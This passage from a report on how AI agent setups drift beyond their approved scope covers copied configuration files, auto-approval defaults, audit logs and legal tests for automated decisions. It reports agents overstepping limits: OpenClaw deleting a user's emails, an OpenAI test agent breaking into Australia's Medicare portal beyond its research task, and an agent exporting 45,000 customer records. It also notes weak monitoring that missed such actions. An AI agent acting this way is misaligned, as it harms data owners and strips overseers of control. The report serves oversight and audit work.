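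For Yue, any of these would have limited the damage to a few emails or none. Saving as a draft fits best, because it is what she had asked for. She could have seen hundreds of emails under the label and taken the label off the ones she wanted to keep.

Holding the reply would have helped Cursor only if the person who read it knew there was no one-device rule. Support staff probably would have known, though a tired one might have let such a plausible answer through. The stop rule doesn't depend on anyone spotting the false statement, because a sudden rush of tickets about logouts is a sign that something has broken, whether or not the replies are accurate. But the stop rule would have come too late for the first few customers.

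The hardest part is choosing what triggers the fallback. It is safer to use something that ordinary software can count or detect without relying on the model, such as the number of deletions, the occurrence of compaction, or the word "policy" in a reply. A rule to hand over whenever the tool is unsure might never have been triggered in Sam's case, because Sam's email expressed no doubt. A fallback that exists only as an instruction in the agent's conversation is also unreliable, since compaction could remove that too.

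Simple triggers like these catch many harmless cases. If a trigger holds back 5 per cent of 500 messages a day, staff can easily read the 25 it holds. But if a problem occurs once in 2,000 messages, they will see one only about every four days, even if the trigger never misses one. They will read about a hundred held messages for each one that matters, and after a few quiet weeks somebody is likely to suggest turning the trigger off.

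## How one team's agent setup spreads to others

A fallback protects only the team that has it, and another team can copy the agent without copying the fallback. Suppose the kitchen shop also has a team that serves restaurants. In October that team's manager hears that the support team no longer issues refunds by hand, and asks the engineer for the same setup. The engineer copies it that afternoon, including the supervisor's account and its £150 limit.

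Restaurants pay by monthly invoice, and the restaurant team already deducts missing items from the bill. The setup it copied from the support team doesn't check for these deductions, because household customers pay when they order, so the tool refunds a missing pan that the restaurant team has also deducted. The restaurant manager never asked who had approved the tool, because a setup that colleagues have used for a month looks approved. The support team knew it had departed from the handbook, as happens in normalization of deviance, but the restaurant team sees only how the tool works.

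A setup can travel by several routes, and each leaves something behind:

| Route | What the new users get | What they may not get |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file in a code project | Actions the agent may take without asking | The reasons for allowing them, and the other protections the first team had |
| Shared instructions or skill | A description of how to do the task | The narrow access the author had, and the person who checked the results |
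| Template in a low-code builder | The steps, and sometimes the connected accounts | The exceptions the first team handled by hand |
| Vendor update | A new function or default | A review, since the company approved an earlier version |

### Settings that travel with the code

Coding agents take much of their configuration from files in the project itself. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Galster, Abubakar and colleagues, 2026) identified eight ways to configure five such tools, including settings, written instructions and skills, which are reusable descriptions of how to do a task. A developer who downloads a project normally gets these files with the code. Some of these files list the actions an agent may take on its own, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Some developers also keep their personal settings in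 separate projects called "dotfiles", and anyone can copy from the public ones.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) and *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) include the same ready-made settings file for Claude Code. It lets the agent run almost any shell command without approval, but blocks web searches, common download commands and the reading of saved keys. It also turns on a sandbox, which limits what the commands can reach. The two papers may come from one research group, so the match isn't evidence that one team copied another. But copying the setup takes little effort, because the setup guide consists of a few commands and a block of text to paste.

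The web block presumably stops an agent from looking up the answer when researchers want it to reproduce a published finding. A company that borrowed the file would probably remove the block, because its developers need online documentation, and might turn off the sandbox if it interfered with their work. The broad permission to run shell commands would remain. The file includes no reasons for its rules, and its format, standard JSON, doesn't allow comments.

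### How often projects copy agent files

The highest published figure for duplicated configuration files is misleading. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, reports that 10.1 per cent of configuration files in a sample of 10,008 public projects were exact duplicates of files in other projects, after adjusting for copies of whole projects. Madatha presents this as a finding about agents, but 24,436 of the roughly 30,581 files counted are GitHub Actions workflows, which automate jobs such as building and testing software and don't configure coding agents. The 3,075 duplicates could all be workflows, or they could include up to half of the 6,145 agent files. Madatha works for an IT company and uses the study to argue for a tool he built to manage such files.

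Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub projects in October 2026 and found agent instruction files in 26.3 per cent of them. Only 3.4 per cent of these sets of instructions shared a paragraph word for word with files from at least two other owners. In about half of those, a tool had generated or inserted some of the text. One per cent of all the sets were near-duplicates of another owner's file.

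Zarzycki's method probably misses a good deal of copying. If a developer borrows a file and rewords it, the method finds no match. He also compared only files from different owners, so he would not have counted a company pasting one file into ten of its own projects, which is the kind of copying most relevant to boundary creep.

His study also covers written instructions, which don't grant permissions. UpGuard's collection of settings files, described earlier, shows what developers allowed but not where they got their rules. The evidence that teams copy each other's permissions is therefore thin, but copying is easy to do and hard to detect.

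### Safety rules without their reasons

Even an exact copy of an instruction file usually lacks the first team's reasons for its rules. Zarzycki used language models to label the statements in these files and found that 74 per cent of the directives gave no reason. Only 10.8 per cent of projects cited an incident or other evidence for any of their rules. A rule such as "ask before changing the billing folder" could come from an expensive mistake or from one developer's preference. If the second team can't tell which, it is likely to delete the rule when it becomes inconvenient.

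Many files have no safety rules to copy. Zarzycki estimates that about 28 per cent of files contain something about security, after correcting for the model's tendency to apply labels too freely. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) cites an earlier study of 2,303 files that put the share at 14.8 per cent. The two studies sampled different projects, so the gap isn't evidence that teams have become more careful. Madatha found explicit permission limits in 31 of his 6,145 agent files, though he warns that his detection software was fragile.

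Where a security rule exists, it is often only a request to the model. Yan studied 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and found that the product had built-in controls that could enforce only about 4 to 16 per cent of the security rules he identified, depending on how strictly he defined a match. For example, a setting can enforce "never run npm publish" by blocking that command, which releases a software package, but no built-in setting can enforce "never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret. His search found about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of complete files, so the percentages apply only to the kinds of rule it could find.

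The first team may have enforced the instruction with a script that scans for secrets before any code leaves the company. If the script is stored elsewhere, a second team that copies the instruction file won't get the script, and may well assume that something enforces the word "never".

Zarzycki found that 81.8 per cent of popular projects had edited their instructions since creating them. But in Madatha's sample, which includes many obscure projects, 58 per cent of agent files had never changed. A copy that is never revised keeps the assumptions of whoever wrote the original.

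### Skills and templates

Galster and colleagues studied 2,853 projects that configure coding tools. Few of them shared skills, and most of those that did had only one or two. The skills were mainly written instructions rather than programs. Such a skill has no access of its own, so the agent follows it with the permissions of whoever runs it. A skill for closing duplicate tickets may be harmless when its author can close only their own team's tickets, but an administrator who runs the same skill could close tickets across the company.

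Low-code agent builders let staff assemble agents from ready-made steps without programming, and also copy whole workflows. For example, a purchasing team might have a template that answers suppliers' emails and ends with a "send" step. A second team that copies the template gets that step on the first day, even though the first team may have added it only after months of reading drafts. Depending on the product, the copy either asks its new owner to connect an email account or keeps using the original owner's connection. Being asked to connect an account is a chance to reconsider what the agent should be able to do, but to most people it probably feels like the last step of an installation. This is an inference from how such products work, and we can't tell from the studies of code projects how often it happens.

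### Updates to tools a company has already approved

A company usually approves a product by name. If it approves an email assistant that writes drafts, and the vendor later adds a "send" function, staff may reasonably assume the approval covers sending. The tool's role then widens even though nobody at the company has copied or configured anything.

Claude Code has had two documented changes of this general kind, although neither added a send button. One came on 18 September 2026, when it began reading a file called AGENTS.md in projects that have no CLAUDE.md, its own instruction file. Developers had written many of those files for other agents. Four weeks later, 2,566 of the projects in Zarzycki's census had only an AGENTS.md. Most of this text is probably harmless to share, since it covers things like coding style and how to build the software. But an instruction to publish changes as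 soon as the tests pass could be safe for an agent in a sealed test environment and unsafe for one on a developer's laptop.

The larger change came in August, when Anthropic made its automated check the default in place of approval prompts. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic made this decision openly and had some evidence for it. But it can't know what each customer's agents can access, and a customer that kept the new default had less human review without having decided to.

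An update can also replace a customer's own check. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had built a prototype that automatically approved routine actions, about 90 per cent of them all, and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He shelved it when the automated check became available. The new check may be more accurate than a busy colleague, but under Zhou's design a person would still have seen the actions most likely to cause harm.

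### OpenClaw arrives at work

OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, spread in early 2026 largely through the enthusiasm of individual users. The security company Snyk, quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), described engineers setting up autonomous loops that fix tests and open pull requests while the engineers are away from their desks. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and somebody normally reviews it before it is accepted. If someone hears about these loops and builds a similar one to answer customers, its replies go out without that review.

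In China, people could get a working agent by paying an engineer who set it up and then left. According to Adversa AI's *OpenClaw proved high-agency AI works*, engineers charged 500 yuan (about $72) to install OpenClaw on site, and local governments in Shenzhen, Wuxi and Hefei offered subsidies of up to 5 million yuan to businesses that built applications with it.

Some employers responded by restricting OpenClaw. In January, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of his startup to keep the agent, then called Clawdbot, "off all company hardware and away from work-linked accounts", according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. The Korean companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun banned it, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor.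 The entry mentions data exposure incidents and government warnings. The security vendor Adversa reports on its blog that China's industry ministry issued an advisory and barred OpenClaw from banks, state-owned companies and government agencies, but the blog is weak evidence of exactly what the ministry ordered.

Accounts of Meta's response differ. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), also AI-generated, lists Meta among the companies that banned the tool. In the Wired report, one executive warned only his own team that they could be fired for running OpenClaw on their usual work laptops. Adversa AI says Meta acted in mid-February after an internal incident. That incident was probably not the loss of Yue's emails, because her agent was sorting messages by whether they were older than 15 February.

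These bans are poor evidence of how many employees had connected OpenClaw to work accounts. Grad began his message by saying that staff had probably seen the tool trending online, so he may have acted before anyone installed it. A ban on one product also doesn't settle what agents in general may do, so an employee who obeys it can still connect a different agent to the same inbox.

If an employee gave OpenClaw full access on the first day, their own use of it didn't drift. But their choice widened the boundary for the whole company, because software could now act through a work account without the employer having decided to allow it.

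### Counting agents that nobody registered

Shadow agents are agents that run without registration or approval. Most surveys that try to count them come from security vendors, which benefit from a high number if they sell software for finding such agents. A neutral sponsor's survey would also be unreliable, because managers would have to estimate how many agents their company doesn't know about. Their answers are better evidence of how worried they are than of how many agents exist. A scan of the software connected to a company's accounts would give a more reliable count, provided the vendor explained how it chose the companies and what it counted as an agent.

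The Decision Lab cites an OECD employer survey for its claim that systems for scheduling, monitoring and evaluating workers often gain functions after a firm adopts them. The survey covered more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, and many of the tools it asked about need not use AI. The OECD's policy brief on the results, *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, does not report that tools gained functions after adoption, so the claim is unconfirmed.

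The brief reports that more than three-quarters of American managers said their firms provided at least ten of the 15 kinds of tool in the survey. Those firms may have added functions one by one or bought them all in a single package. Among managers who used such tools, 28 per cent said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision. Either boundary creep or a badly planned purchase could cause that uncertainty.

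### One setup for a whole company

A company can also spread a setup deliberately. The healthcare technology company Garner Health rolled out Claude Code to all 550 employees in February 2026, according to Vorwerck. It connected the tool to its systems for customer records, support tickets and company data. The engineering department shares a standard set of skills, and the company automatically collects data on how people use the tool (telemetry). Evan Magnussen, who manages the platform engineering team, said it "would be very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without telemetry.

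A central roll-out makes it clear whom to ask about the setup and lets the company correct mistakes in one place. But a mistake can also reach everyone at once, whereas a bad settings file reaches only those who copy it.

Garner's roll-out left some permissions to teams and individual employees. Magnussen and most of his colleagues use the automated check in every session, but Vorwerck doesn't report that the company required it for all 550 employees. Teams that work on core intellectual property have adjusted how permissive the check is. Magnussen configured his own not to approve Slack messages or emails, because he doesn't like Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people. Vorwerck presents this as Magnussen's personal adjustment. If his colleagues haven't done the same, the company has standardised its engineering workflow but let each employee decide whether Claude can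 send messages without their approval.

Careful users also have limits that aren't in any settings file. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off the automated mode when he works on live systems and checks each action by hand. Zhou does the same when Claude reviews a colleague's code, so he can read each review before it goes out. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they may be more careful than most. A new colleague who copied their settings would get the automated mode, but would have to learn from Kunsman or Zhou when to turn it off.

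## What logs fail to show

Suppose an auditor visits the kitchen shop in December and asks when the support tool began to act without review. The settings history has an entry for auto-send in June, and the "connect refunds" work item dates from September. The auditor could reasonably answer June, but representatives had stopped reading the drafts by April, about two months earlier.

The mistake wouldn't be visible in the ticket system. An entry such as "sent by Priya, 10:42" would be accurate whether Priya wrote the reply herself, read and approved the tool's draft, or sent the draft without reading it.

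Even a change to an AI tool's settings may not appear in the log an auditor would check. In October 2025, Microsoft told customers that the audit log for Microsoft 365, its office software, would begin to include administrators' changes to agents in Copilot, its AI assistant (Microsoft, 2025). The company switched this on between late October and mid-November, so an auditor who wanted to know when a firm had changed an agent's settings that summer would have needed another record.

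Ordinary logs can omit some actions, or fail to record who or what took them and in what order. Even a complete log is of little use if nobody reads it.

### One name for a person and an agent

When a log records only the account, a reader can't tell an agent's actions from those of the user whose permissions it inherited. Kiro worked under an AWS engineer's role, and Amazon hasn't published its logs from the outage, so outsiders can't check whether Kiro appears in them.

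The origin of finished work can also be unclear. Wang and colleagues cite a class action alleging that GitHub's Copilot, a coding tool, reproduces open-source code without attribution. A developer who accepts a suggestion can't tell whether it is new or copied from a project whose licence now applies to their own, and the code doesn't record which.

Wang and colleagues class 224 of their 695 incidents as "unclear provenance", in which people couldn't tell where something came from, what a machine had generated or whether a person had checked it. Most of the 224 involve a single piece of content with a false source, such as a newspaper article that ChatGPT invented and attributed to a real reporter, so the figure isn't a count of misleading logs.

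A company can partly close this gap by giving each agent its own account and recording who started it. That would have distinguished Kiro's actions from the engineer's, but it helps little with a drafting tool. Priya did press send, so her name belongs in the log, but the auditor still doesn't know whether she read the reply.

### Actions without their sequence

A company that builds its own agent on Anthropic's models sends requests through the public API, and one task may involve many requests. Anthropic has no reliable way to group those requests into sessions, so in its February study it had to analyse these agents' actions one at a time.

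In the shop's refund loop, for example, each action looks ordinary on its own, and an observer has to put the actions in order to see that no person comes between them.

Anthropic estimated that 73 per cent of the actions had a human in the loop in some way. The figure was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. Claude made these classifications, and researchers checked a sample by hand. Claude was nearly always right when it labelled an action as having no human involvement, but it sometimes labelled actions as having involvement when there was none. For instance, a conversation may contain a person's words only because the agent is moderating them. Anthropic therefore treats its figures as upper bounds.

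Anthropic warns that customers may review an agent's work later, in systems Anthropic can't observe. People could therefore eventually check more than 73 per cent of actions, since that upper bound covers only the involvement visible in the requests. Anthropic also can't tell whether the financial trades that Claude orders take place.

The company that runs the agent could attach the ticket number to every action and record each time a person stepped in. An auditor should ask the company for this record, since the model's supplier probably can't reconstruct it.

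### Actions missing from the log

In 2025, a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot reportedly let users open and summarise files without creating an audit log entry (AI Incident Database, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*). Microsoft fixed the fault on 17 August and reportedly chose not to notify customers. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) describes no specific harm.

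The fault matters because when a log has no record of anyone opening a salary file, auditors often conclude that nobody did. For the period before the fix, that conclusion was unsafe for files Copilot could access, and a customer who never heard about the fault would have had no reason to doubt the log.

Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, a guide from a company that sells log-analysis software, explains that the Microsoft 365 audit log records when people use Copilot but not the text of their prompts or its replies. Microsoft leaves out this text, along with the subject lines and text of emails, for privacy and security. An auditor could learn from the log that an employee used Copilot at 10:42, but not whether the email they sent a minute later was Copilot's draft word for word. Investigators can collect prompts with a separate Microsoft tool.

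### How OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach

Between about 4 and 5 am Australian time on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Other reports date the breach to 18 June, probably because of the time difference. OpenAI was testing the agent and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The agent did see aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

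OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an address for security tip-offs from the public, where staff found it almost 36 hours later during a daily sweep. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

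OpenAI evidently had a record of what its agent did, because it found the breach by reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs, but it seems nobody had examined that record closely enough before. A different incident prompted the review, an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July. It isn't clear whether monitoring software missed the breach during the June run or OpenAI had no such monitoring.

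OpenAI already knew about the breach, so the delay from August to September had another cause. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it is better to inform those affected "even with partial information".

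In the Australian case, the evidence supports a failure of detection but not necessarily of logging. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agrees that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. None of these accounts claims that the portal's logs were missing or incomplete. The portal may have recorded anything from very little to everything the agent did, even though nobody noticed at the time.

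There is also no evidence that the breach came from boundary creep. The reports describe an agent that exceeded its task during a test, but don't mention anyone who had stopped reviewing its steps.

The case shows how hard it is to review logs after the event. OpenAI is reviewing tests going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day, and AI models do much of the reading. An OpenAI estimate quoted in Sada El-Balad's *كارثة بـ500 ألف دولار يوميا.. OpenAI تنفق ثروة لكشف ما فعله وكلاؤها* is that one person reading 240 words a minute without sleep would need about 66 million years to read it all. At that scale, people can only choose what software should look for and check what it finds.

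Regular searching can shorten the delay considerably. When OpenAI discovered that its agents had also accessed non-public bushfire data on a New South Wales government site, it told the state after a 48-hour review. But some actions finish before anyone can read about them. Wang and colleagues describe a financial firm's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after a request phrased as routine administration, and the log recorded the export only after the data had left.

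### A log that could answer the auditor

The kitchen shop could have kept a log designed to show review as well as sending. In the invented rows below, the time runs from when the draft appears on the representative's screen to when they press send. The rule version identifies which settings applied. Version 1 requires a person to release every reply, and version 2 allows auto-send for routine tickets.

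| Date | Proposer | Approver | Time to approval | Words changed | Permission used | Rule version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Tool | Priya | 74 seconds | 12 | Send as Priya | 1 |
| 10 February | Tool | Tom | 58 seconds | 0 | Send as Tom | 1 |
| 17 February | Tool | Priya | 41 seconds | 5 | Send as Priya | 1 |
| 7 April | Tool | Tom | 4 seconds | 0 | Send as Tom | 1 |
| 14 April | Tool | Priya | 19 seconds | 1 | Send as Priya | 1 |
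| 21 April | Tool | Priya | 3 seconds | 0 | Send as Priya | 1 |
| 9 June | Tool | Priya | 4 seconds | 0 | Send as Priya | 1 |
| 16 June | Tool | None | None | 0 | Send as supervisor | 2 |

The approval times fall sharply between February and April, while the rule version stays the same until June. Review had therefore weakened well before anyone changed a setting. The auditor could say that Tom probably stopped reading some replies sometime between 10 February and 7 April, and that the tool was sending routine replies by itself by 16 June. A full log, with hundreds of rows a week, would narrow both dates. It would probably also show that different people stopped reading at different times, so no single date would apply to the whole team.

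Two simple measures summarise the change:

| Month | Released within five seconds | Sent unedited |
|---|---|---|
| February | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| April | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| June | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All rows | 4 of 8 (50 per cent) | 5 of 8 (62.5 per cent) |

Whether five seconds is a useful limit depends on the length of the draft. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 20 words in five seconds, so nobody can have read an 80-word reply properly in that time. A one-line confirmation of a delivery date can be read that quickly, so the shop should exclude very short drafts or set a lower limit for them. A long approval time is much weaker evidence than a short one, because Priya may have opened the draft and then answered the phone.

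The measures are more useful together. As with the doctors' replies, a rising share of unedited messages may only mean that the drafts are good. Tom's 58 seconds on 10 February fit that explanation. But if most replies also go out faster than anyone could read them, better drafts can't fully explain the rise.

The table counts the auto-sent reply of 16 June as released within five seconds, although nobody released it. If the shop excluded auto-sent replies, the share released within five seconds could fall, which would look like more careful review even though people were reviewing fewer replies. Suppose representatives release 60 of every 100 replies within five seconds, and the tool then starts sending 50 of those 60 automatically. Only 10 of the remaining 50 are fast, so the share falls from 60 to 20 per cent.

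Once the tool started issuing refunds, the log would need a ticket number on each row to connect the refund to the reply. The permission column would show "refund up to £150" for the first time. The shop would also have to check for missing rows, for instance by comparing the number of emails its mail server sent each day with the number in the log.

Someone must then act on the measures of supervision. Wang and colleagues describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver used Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, for 37 minutes of his last trip. His hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The system measured precisely how little he was supervising and warned him, but the car kept going.

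### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, which include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and education. The shop's support tool would almost certainly not count. Three articles set out the main duties:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in use.
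- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise.
- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, with the same exception.

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

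Even when the articles apply, they don't necessarily require a log like the shop's. Article 12 doesn't generally require a record of who reviewed an output or how long they took. For remote biometric identification, however, such as matching a face against a database to find a person, the log must identify the people who verified the result, but it need not show how carefully they checked. A drop in reviewers' attention also doesn't count as a modification of the system.

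A gradual change can take longer than the minimum retention period. If the shop were subject to the Act and deleted its logs after six months, the February rows would be gone by the end of August. The auditor in December would see only the later replies and could conclude that four seconds was the normal approval time. The shop could avoid this by keeping monthly totals for longer than the individual rows.

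### The cost of timing approvals

A log that times each approval to the second is also a form of workplace surveillance. It could show who slows down after lunch, who struggles with written English and who was distracted on a particular afternoon. A manager who obtained the log to protect customers could later use it to rank staff, which would itself be function creep. The AI Act treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, so a company that used a model to score its reviewers could take on the Act's duties for that model. A spreadsheet that counts seconds probably wouldn't qualify as AI, but staff may find it just as intrusive.

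People can also game both measures. A representative who knows about the five-second limit can wait six seconds before pressing send, or change "Hi" to "Hello" so that the reply counts as edited. Amazon's staff gave AI agents pointless tasks to climb a leaderboard that supposedly had no effect on their performance reviews, so a promise not to use the figures in appraisals may not prevent gaming. Planted errors are harder to game because the representative has to find the mistake, though staff could warn each other about them.

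The shop could reduce the intrusion by reporting only team totals and deleting names after a few weeks. But in a team of nine with equal workloads, one person who starts releasing every draft unread raises the team's share of fast approvals by at most 11 percentage points. The head of support could easily mistake that rise for the effect of a month of simple tickets.

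## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Records of how long people spend on approvals could matter in court as well as in an audit. European data protection law restricts significant decisions about people that are fully automated, and the UK and California have related rules. Whether a decision counts as automated depends partly on what people do with the machine's output, so a company can come under these rules if its staff stop checking that output.

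### The SCHUFA credit score

SCHUFA, a private German company, calculates credit scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and supplies them to lenders. A woman known in the court papers as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. Her attempt to find out more led to *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

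OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ appealed, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU how to interpret Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law.

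Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The CJEU identified three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.
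3. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The CJEU concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Treating the score as mere preparation would have left a gap in the law. SCHUFA would owe applicants no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Article 22 therefore prohibits such scoring unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

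Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* describes SCHUFA's customer as the one making the automated decision, but the CJEU treated the score itself as the decision, so the duties fall on SCHUFA. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* says banks followed the scores for almost all credit decisions, even if people were involved, but the Wiesbaden court's finding concerned only refusals after a low score. The CJEU didn't examine what the bank's employees did, so it didn't rule on whether a quick sign-off counts as human involvement.

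### How the same software can cross the line

Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about how a lender uses the score. That use can change while the software stays the same.

Suppose a bank's loan officers at first respond to a low credit score by asking for payslips, and still lend to a third of low-scoring applicants. Five years later they refuse nearly all of them, because the score has proved reliable. The formula hasn't changed, and an officer still signs each refusal. But on the CJEU's reasoning, the score was once preparation for a decision and now counts as a decision itself, so the agency that calculates it has become subject to Article 22 because of how its customers use the score.

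The kitchen shop's staff changed in the same way in April, though a refund for a saucepan is probably too minor to fall under Article 22. The SCHUFA case isn't evidence of boundary creep, because the judgment describes the bank's practice but not how that practice developed. The bank may have refused applicants with low scores from the start.

It is also hard to say when the change would take effect. The CJEU gave no percentage for "almost all" and no way to measure "strongly", so the bank in the example could not name the month when the agency's position changed.

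### A recruiter who agrees 98 per cent of the time

A hypothetical example shows how the tests differ. Each month, a screening tool at a hotel chain marks 1,000 job applications "reject", and a recruiter has to confirm or overturn each one. In January she overturned 250 and spent about two minutes on each application, enough to read a 480-word CV. By September she was overturning 20 and spending four seconds on each application, though the tool had not changed. Her monthly review had fallen from 33 hours to 67 minutes.

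The EU test probably covers her rejections. The GDPR's introductory text gives online recruitment "without any human intervention" as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover, and 98 per cent is close to "almost all cases". However, SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, and the CJEU relied partly on the gap in legal protection this created. The hotel chain runs the tool and rejects the applicants itself, so a court might instead ask whether the recruiter's click stops the rejection from being "solely" automated, which the CJEU did not decide in SCHUFA.

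The UK test is more direct. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A four-second look and a click would probably not count as meaningful involvement. The test applies to each decision separately, so if the recruiter reads one CV in fifty properly, that rejection may pass while the other 49 fail. It would be hard to tell from the chain which CV the recruiter had read properly.

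The consequences are milder than in the EU. A UK employer may generally make significant decisions by machine, provided it tells people about them and lets them give their views, have a human intervene and contest the result. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data such as health information.

The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". Under that test, the recruiter's rejections would never count as entirely automated, however little she read, because she could always have overturned them.

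**The California test** sets out what a reviewer must do. The state's regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replace[s]" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output without human involvement. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, human involvement requires a reviewer who:

- knows how to interpret and use the output
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision
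- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The recruiter may well meet the first requirement, and her 20 reversals suggest that she meets the third. She fails the second because she doesn't read the CVs. Even if she studied the tool's score carefully, that wouldn't be enough if she ignored the rest of the application. The law firm Kegler Brown explains that if any requirement isn't met, the law treats the decision as made without human involvement.

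The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use automated decisionmaking technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the requirements for it.

| Test | What it asks | Are her four-second rejections automated? |
|---|---|---|
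| EU, after SCHUFA | Does the person deciding draw strongly on the output? | Probably, though the case involved two companies |
| UK, general | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Probably |
| UK, intelligence services | Could a person have changed the decision? | No, if this test applied to her |
| California | Did a competent person with authority review all the relevant information? | Yes |

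### The AI Act and the tool's intended purpose

The EU's AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, and the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The hotel chain's tool would thus have been high-risk in January, when the recruiter still read everything. The guidelines are not binding, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the expected date for a final version.

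Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four alternative grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or does a preparatory task for an assessment. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, notes that the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. The hotel chain's tool evaluates applicants, so it almost certainly can't qualify. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system.

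The two laws therefore treat "preparatory" differently. SCHUFA's score stopped being preparatory because of how lenders used it. Under the AI Act, the exemption depends mainly on what the provider intended the system to do, so a tool could remain formally exempt even as its users come to rely on it for decisions.

Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Suppose the hotel chain buys a general AI assistant to translate applications. A recruiter starts asking it which applicants to reject, and her colleagues copy the prompt. The chain could then have a provider's duties, including technical documentation and a conformity assessment. If no manager knew, the chain might dispute that it had changed the purpose.

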